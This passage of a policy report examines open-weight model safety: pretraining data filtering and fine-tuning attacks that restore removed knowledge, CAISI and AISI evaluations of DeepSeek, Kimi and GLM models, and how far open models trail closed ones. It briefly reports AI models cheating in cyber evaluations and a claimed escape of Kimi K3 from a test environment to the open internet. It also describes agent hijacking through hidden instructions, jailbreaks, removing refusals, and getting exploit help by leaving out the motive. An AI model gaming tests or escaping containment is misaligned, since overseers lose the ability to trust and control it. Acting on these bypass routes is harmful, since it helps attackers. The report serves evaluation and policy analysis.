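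### What it would cost to put the knowledge back

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone equipped to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the Deep Ignorance attacks would cost about $50 in computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text.

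Getting that text may be harder. The dataset used in the attacks, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous material to require rarer expertise. They also say that researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it can do, so the barrier is plausible but its size is unknown.

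As with uncensored models, only one group would have to restore the missing knowledge, because it could upload the result for everyone else.

An attacker may be able to get around data filtering without retraining the model, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could read the answer in the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no tested combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

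This matters because near-frontier models now routinely work with search tools. The test is less alarming than it sounds, however, because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them with the abstract in hand. A person who can find the right abstract gains little from a model that repeats its contents. A model that could find twenty papers, reconcile them and apply them to a failed experiment would be more dangerous, but testing a 6.9-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions provides little evidence about that danger.

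### Experiments in 2026

Later studies tried filtering in other fields and at several model sizes, but their language models had at most about 5 billion parameters, compared with gpt-oss's 117 billion. The results are good evidence about trends but weaker evidence about near-frontier models.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of their training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They also applied an unlearning method to a filtered model after training. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

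| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression helped far more than unlearning, and its advantage grew with size. Suppression did some damage to biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep, but much less than it did to medicine.

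The first column is harder to reconcile with Deep Ignorance. Filtering alone failed after about 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's tests, whereas in Deep Ignorance it still worked after hundreds of millions. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical prose as well as the unfiltered one, and a model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. Deep Ignorance tested knowledge of particular facts. That knowledge matters more for a release decision, but the gap is a reason not to quote a token count as a fixed property of filtering.

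Filtering training data is already the usual safeguard for open-weight models in biology. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, but other researchers later improved some of the model's risky abilities by training it on viral genomes. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied how durable such filtering is in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins.

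The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size, but they were about as good on other proteins. Training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability, using $47 to $79 of computing for the largest model. Between the two largest models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that trend held, restoring even a model a hundred times larger would cost only several thousand dollars. Viral protein sequences are also available in public databases, so a shortage of data, which might protect a language model, offers little protection here.

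*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to keep a model's sensitive knowledge without publishing it. The researchers add small modules to a model and steer what it learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module. Deleting the virology module, for example, leaves a model much like one that never saw the virology data. A developer could give the complete model to a vetted laboratory and publish the weights without that module, keeping some of the control over access that an open-weight release normally gives up.

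Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters this way. In a comparison at 800 million parameters, the modular model and ordinary filtered models both resisted malicious fine-tuning well, while a model trained to unlearn the material recovered almost all of it. When a subject was removed, larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size, but they were still better at that subject than smaller models. An attacker would care about this remaining ability, regardless of how it compares with that of an unreleased version.

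### Filtering in released models

For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful material from the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. gpt-oss still did well on the long-form questions about biological threats once its refusals were removed. The filters may have missed relevant documents, or the model may have learned much of what it needed from ordinary biology. The filters' effect can't be measured without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

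Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did make such a comparison in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, using models they trained for the purpose. Removing material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, with no loss of useful abilities. That reduction would still leave much of the knowledge in place.

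O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed, how much, or whether the filtering had worked. An evaluation gate needs evidence that it worked, and a test in which the developer tries to teach the model the removed material. OpenAI did not run such a test on gpt-oss.

In July 2026, some developers of open weights still did not rely on filtering. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company decided to publish its Inkling models based on test results, including tests of copies fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It describes filtering as "an active research question rather than an established solution".

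### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Thinking Machines gives a good reason to expect filtering to work in biology. Much of the field consists of findings about particular organisms, reagents and conditions, which a model learns from specific documents and can't easily deduce without them. The company adds that a capable enough model might still reconstruct some of the missing findings by general reasoning, so the protection could weaken as models improve.

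O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowledge and tendencies. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and sometimes ended up with models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for habits such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, which require no special information.

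Hacking depends on some specialised facts, but most of the skill is in understanding programs. To find a flaw, a model has to work out what a piece of code does and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended. Fixing ordinary bugs takes the same skill. A developer could filter hacking tutorials and descriptions of known attacks out of the training data, but to remove the underlying skill it would have to remove much of the code too. That would make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main reasons people use these models.

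OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss support the same conclusion. Extra training on hacking challenges made little difference, so leaving such material out would probably make little difference too. Z.AI described the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3 as "emergent" in the title of an announcement about a coding model.

Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the four subjects they separated into modules, with some success. But they measured how well the models predicted text, and a model that is bad at predicting a security paper might still be able to find a flaw in a program. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. In biology a developer can give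 up a broad area such as virology and still have a useful general model, but the equivalent area for hacking is programming, which a useful general model needs.

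## Government evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models

No safeguard built into a model's weights is reliable yet, so anyone responding to an open-weight release needs to know what the model can do. DeepSeek and Alibaba published no dangerous-capability results with their models, and the US government began publishing its own in September 2025. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. Britain's AISI joined CAISI in assessing Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

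| Model | Released | Report published | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January, May and August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, hijacking, jailbreaks, political content, cost |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, political content |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, abstract reasoning, cost |
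| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, hijacking, harmful requests |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026, weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | Cyber |

### How CAISI tests a downloaded model

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers, rather than through an API from Z.AI or another company. It therefore needed nobody's permission, and Z.AI could not see the questions or give the testers a more cautious version of the model. This method also shows how the model behaves as downloaded, without any filter that a provider adds.

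CAISI warns that tests of the hosted services might give different results, especially on safeguards. The host mattered in one outside audit. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not.

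A badly configured model can score too low, so CAISI uses the developer's recommended settings and first tries to reproduce some of the developer's results. CAISI matched Z.AI's scores for GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks. The capability tests use questions or tasks with checkable results, such as repairing a program or breaking into a deliberately vulnerable one. On longer tasks, the model works as an agent, using tools within a fixed budget.

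CAISI also tests whether outsiders can hijack such an agent. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to turn it against its user. CAISI's examples are stealing the user's data and running malware. To test safeguards, CAISI asks the model directly for harmful help, then repeats the request with publicly known jailbreaks.

Hijacking harms the person using the agent, so it mostly concerns companies that build products on a model and makes little difference to a criminal who runs the model privately. For an evaluation gate, capability results matter most because users can easily remove a model's refusals.

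### The DeepSeek and Kimi reports of 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first report, which compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The American models' lead was largest in cybersecurity and software engineering, where the best of them solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best performer.

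R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, but agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's own test of R1 had produced a similar figure.

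In December, CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking alongside the earlier ones. The table shows scores, in per cent, for three of the eight benchmarks. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 63.0 |
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
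| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 25.4 |

In the September comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss beat all three DeepSeek models on both hacking benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, so the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity was American. Kimi K2 Thinking later beat gpt-oss on CVE-Bench but not on Cybench. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 in cybersecurity. That is fair for Cybench, where the two tied, but less so for CVE-Bench, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher.

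The scores depend heavily on the test set-up. DeepSeek had reported 49.2% for R1 on SWE-bench Verified, about twice what CAISI measured. CAISI has since said that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, token budgets and the software around the model. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one report than across reports.

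CAISI's key findings from 2025 did not address whether these models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the researchers cautioned that the DeepSeek results were preliminary and limited to the domains they had tested.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not afterward pick the ones that made V4 Pro look worse.

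V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private benchmark than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers cannot train on a test they have never seen, which may explain part of the difference, but PortBench could also be harder.

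The evidence on hacking was limited. CAISI reported one cyber benchmark, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, on which V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI ran only some of the challenges on V4 Pro and estimated its overall score statistically. CAISI's report had no results on hijacking or harmful requests. AISI, which also tested V4 Pro, found that it occasionally refused hacking tasks and that repeating the request a few times overcame these refusals.

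CAISI examined GLM-5.2 much more thoroughly. It finished the evaluation on 8 July, 22 days after Z.AI published the weights, and released the assessment nine days later (CAISI, 2026). Z.AI had reported no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards.

GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on the capture-the-flag challenges and 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model for hacking, scored 65.6% and 57.2%. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable as Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

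GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek had. CAISI took the best of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept refining its attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused harmful requests depended on how CAISI framed them. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, such as sabotage, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which stated no criminal motive and gave it up to 300 turns to build an attack on a flawed program. An attacker could therefore get help from the unmodified model by leaving out the motive.

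GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI's biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a long, confident and wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure. CAISI also did not test a copy with the refusals removed. The assessment therefore gives no estimate of how much GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI tried to establish this for gpt-oss by fine-tuning it. CAISI may have such results and consider them too sensitive to publish.

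Leaving the refusals in place matters less for the hacking scores, because GLM-5.2 didn't refuse the work. Those scores could still be too low for other reasons. AISI, which tested GLM-5.2 separately, says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for the capability comparison. This is the right way to find out which model is more capable, but the public cannot use the closed models without those safeguards. A criminal has to choose between a stronger model whose developer may block the request and a weaker one that nobody monitors, and may get further with the weaker one. CAISI's safeguard tests are more useful for assessing that choice, since they used the closed models as customers get them and GLM-5.2 as someone who downloaded it would run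 it.

### What the institutes found in Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model immediately beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking of front-end coding, and that Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights.

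They ran two tests. The first, ExploitBench, was developed at Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The model earns credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program or reading and changing its memory. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

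The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times. The ExploitBench average for the American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
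| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 earned its entire 32% score from intermediate steps and never got as far as running its own code, so the score does not mean that it successfully attacked a third of the flaws. A person who could complete the attacks might still save time by using K3 for the early steps, but ExploitBench does not measure that.

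K3's result on the simulated network attack is more worrying, because it completed all 32 steps in one of ten runs. Only four publicly released closed models had done so in earlier tests, and the best two succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for a criminal with many potential victims. But the simulation is easier than a real attack, because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

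K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. K3 led in front-end coding but was far behind in exploiting software, which shows that a general ranking is a poor guide to dangerous capability. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the contrast. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about attacks. If this is right, a closed developer's safeguards can limit what its imitators learn. But other explanations fit the scores equally well, such as Moonshot putting most of its effort into ordinary programming.

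The K3 assessment was narrower than the one of GLM-5.2. The institutes ran only selected tests, citing the specifics of K3's "hosting setup", and based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone. Two days earlier, AISI had reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Undetected cheating can inflate a score, and the K3 assessment does not discuss whether K3 cheated.

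### Could the assessment have affected the release?

The institutes published their findings before the weights came out, which CAISI had not done for any of the other models. But Moonshot had already set the release date, and neither government had authority over it. The assessment contained no recommendation about the release, and the institutes had not announced beforehand what result would lead them to ask for a delay.

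If K3 had matched the leading models and achieved full code execution on 20 flaws, officials could have spent the four days asking Moonshot or the Chinese government to delay the release, or asking Hugging Face not to host the model. Any of them could have declined, and one copy on another site would have been enough to spread the model. Officials could also have told companies to fix their systems quickly, without Moonshot's cooperation, but four days is little time to secure a network.

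The findings were ambiguous about whether K3 should be released. K3 added nothing to what the best closed models could do, but it was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the strongest hacking model already available to download. Whether K3 posed a significant marginal risk depended on which of these was the baseline, and nobody had to settle that question before Moonshot released it.

Moonshot launched the K3 service eleven days before publishing the weights, which gave two governments time to run a few tests. A developer that promised to wait for such results, and to withhold the weights if the model scored above an agreed level, would have something close to an evaluation gate. Moonshot made no such promise, and fuller testing had to wait until after the release, when it could no longer inform the decision to publish. AISI had said that it would run its usual cyber tests on K3 once the weights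 were public.

In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that K3 had escaped a third party's test environment in August and reached the open internet.

### Why GLM-5.2 has two ExploitBench scores

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment (24.4% according to The Decoder). Both assessments tested the model on the same 41 flaws, and neither document explains the difference.

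Chance could account for some of the difference, since a model's score varies between runs. CAISI gave an uncertainty of 0.9 points for the first score, and the second is three points higher. A gap that large would be unusual from chance alone, but not impossible, because the second score also has some error.

The three-point difference more likely comes from a change in the test set-up. For the first score, CAISI used its own version of ExploitBench, allowed the model 300 messages per task and turned on a feature called AutoNudge. The joint assessment does not specify these settings, and a larger budget or different software around the model could easily account for the difference.

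The discrepancy doesn't change the ranking, but it changes the size of K3's lead, which is about eight points within the joint assessment and would be nearly eleven against the earlier score. It would matter more under a policy with a fixed threshold. If the limit were 23%, GLM-5.2 would pass in one report and fail in the other, so a threshold means little unless the rule also specifies the message budget and the software.

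### Did the reports also serve trade policy?

Lutnick presented the first DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The report's findings on price and popularity had little to do with safety. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would build support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

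Eric Hartford made the most forceful criticism in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calling the report "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation". Hartford makes uncensored models, so he has a stake in the argument. He pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware in the weights, and that sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China is a different risk from running its model locally. He also objected that CAISI had used private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check, and had left out open models such as Llama and Mistral.

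Hartford is right to distinguish the service from the weights. His objection about comparisons is only partly right, because CAISI included gpt-oss. But the hijacking comparison was with American frontier models, so the gap might have reflected DeepSeek's smaller spending on safety, as Hartford suggested, more than anything about Chinese or open models in general. GLM-5.2's resistance to the public attacks supports his explanation. Private benchmarks are harder to check, but they also help identify models that do well only on familiar tests, as the V4 Pro results suggest.

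CAISI's later reports make it hard to argue that it skewed its measurements to favor American companies. It found V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In separate tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrower hacking tasks. Cisco and DeepSeek had both published high jailbreak rates for R1 before CAISI tested it.

Outside research also supports CAISI's political findings. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, and that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18% of those involving factually grounded criticism of China. This gap is a good reason for a newspaper to avoid the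 model, but it doesn't show whether the model can help with an attack.

The evidence of a trade motive is therefore stronger in CAISI's choice of what to test, and in how officials presented it, than in the scores. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, lists tests for cyber and biological risks among its official duties, alongside assessing foreign competition and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The same result can be good or bad depending on which of these purposes it is judged by. Lutnick treated DeepSeek's weakness in hacking as a reason to avoid its models, but that weakness is reassuring to someone worried about the misuse of downloadable models.

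The selection of models is harder to defend on safety grounds. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes no assessment of Muse Spark Open, although Meta, like DeepSeek, cannot recall weights it has released. The centre tests American developers' models under voluntary agreements and may have examined Meta's privately, but outsiders cannot compare an unpublished result with the published results for Chinese models.

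By summer 2026, CAISI faced complaints in Congress that it published too little. In August, Khanna objected that it had stopped reporting on censorship and propaganda, which the AI Action Plan had told it to study. He also asked about reports that officials had blocked it from publishing assessments. One CAISI director had left after four days in April, and the next resigned in July.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that critics feared the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, though others thought the move might bring the centre more money. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The same article said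 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August, so the halt was either incomplete or temporary.

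## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

When a closed developer restricts access to a model, defenders gain time only until someone publishes weights that match it. The restriction can therefore work for at most as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It may fail sooner if a rival sells the same capability without restrictions or someone steals the weights.

Estimates published in 2026 of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about two to eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the evaluators tested and how they counted the months.

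### How evaluators count the months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. In May 2026, it estimated an average gap of four months for the year so far, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

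For the May estimate, Epoch AI identified the highest-scoring open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It then found the most recent day on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these comparisons. This rule is generous, and when Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

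Epoch's rule also shortens the lag by counting from the last day the matched closed model was still the best available. Suppose a closed model takes the lead in August, a better one overtakes it in November, and an open-weight model matches the August model in April. The lag is five months under Epoch's rule, which counts from November, but eight months counting from the August release. Eight months is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to restrict a capability, because the capability appeared in August and nobody could download it until April.

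*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. That level of ability was therefore available only in closed models for 64 days, and by 3 December the best downloadable performance was 93 days old.

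To estimate the lag in hacking, Epoch AI uses a cyber index built from about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That put the best open-weight model where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. But Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in August, about five months after GPT-5.4, so the lag at release was shorter. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

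AISI measures the lag from the release of a closed model to the release of a comparable open-weight model. Its July 2026 comparison put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and just under seven months behind on simulated networks. In internal tests of models released from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI also compares release dates, but its general index covers science, mathematics and programming as well as hacking.

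| Evaluator | Date | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, mainly GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
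| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general ability, 4 in hacking |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, as of October |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

### Item response theory

CAISI's figure for V4 Pro draws on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. To combine the results, CAISI adapted item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions, so it can place models on one scale even if they did not all attempt the same tasks.

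Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time, and its chance of success rises the further its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results.

It then reports ability in points. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model has a 50% chance, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%.

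V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, since 10^(460/400) is roughly 14. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time. CAISI converts the gap into months by plotting scores against release dates and comparing the American and Chinese trends.

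The method assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, an assumption that fit V4 Pro poorly. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics benchmarks, scoring 96% to 97%, but scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract puzzles from a partly private set. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, so hacking made up a fifth of the result. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking, and the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched changed from GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) to Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026).

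### Four lags for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek, AISI and CAISI all compared V4 Pro with closed models, and their results put it anywhere from two to eight months behind.

| Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | None given; V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
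| CAISI's general index | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

AISI's two results differ because they come from different kinds of tasks. One comes from 70 short tasks, of which 43 were suitable for people with at most three years' experience in cybersecurity and only eight required an expert. The other comes from a simulated network, where a model must carry a plan through 32 steps. There, V4 Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not itself been at the frontier in hacking. V4 Pro's lag on this test is therefore longer than AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

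AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long job. Either problem would stop an attacker who left the model to work alone, but a skilled attacker could help a model that had lost track.

Token budgets, which limit how much text a model can process while it works, can matter even more. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when it retried its failures with 10 million tokens. Among models released since 2024, this measure has doubled every 5.7 months, so the increase was equivalent to about ten months of progress. The same study puts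 the open-weight model GLM-5 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. Giving only one side the larger budget could therefore erase that lag or more than double it.

AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks, then checked the comparison using 50 million tokens and a larger set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, so the lower token limit does not explain the short-task result.

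Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out price. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. This would reduce the practical lag if V4 Pro failed partly by chance, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

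The lag also depends on which closed model is the reference. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 51 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model released weeks earlier, so a comparison with that model would have shown no lag. An estimate of how long a restriction lasts should use the first closed model with the capability as the reference, even if cheaper or newer models also have it.

### Which way the estimates err

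AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, so their true lag in hacking may be shorter than it measured. People who download the weights can spend months adapting the model and the software around it.

Training towards public benchmarks has the opposite effect, making the lag look shorter. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Epoch's own estimate of the lag relies on public results, so it may be too short. The difference between DeepSeek's estimate of two months and CAISI's estimate of eight fits this explanation.

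Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6. The lag may also be longer on unusual subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

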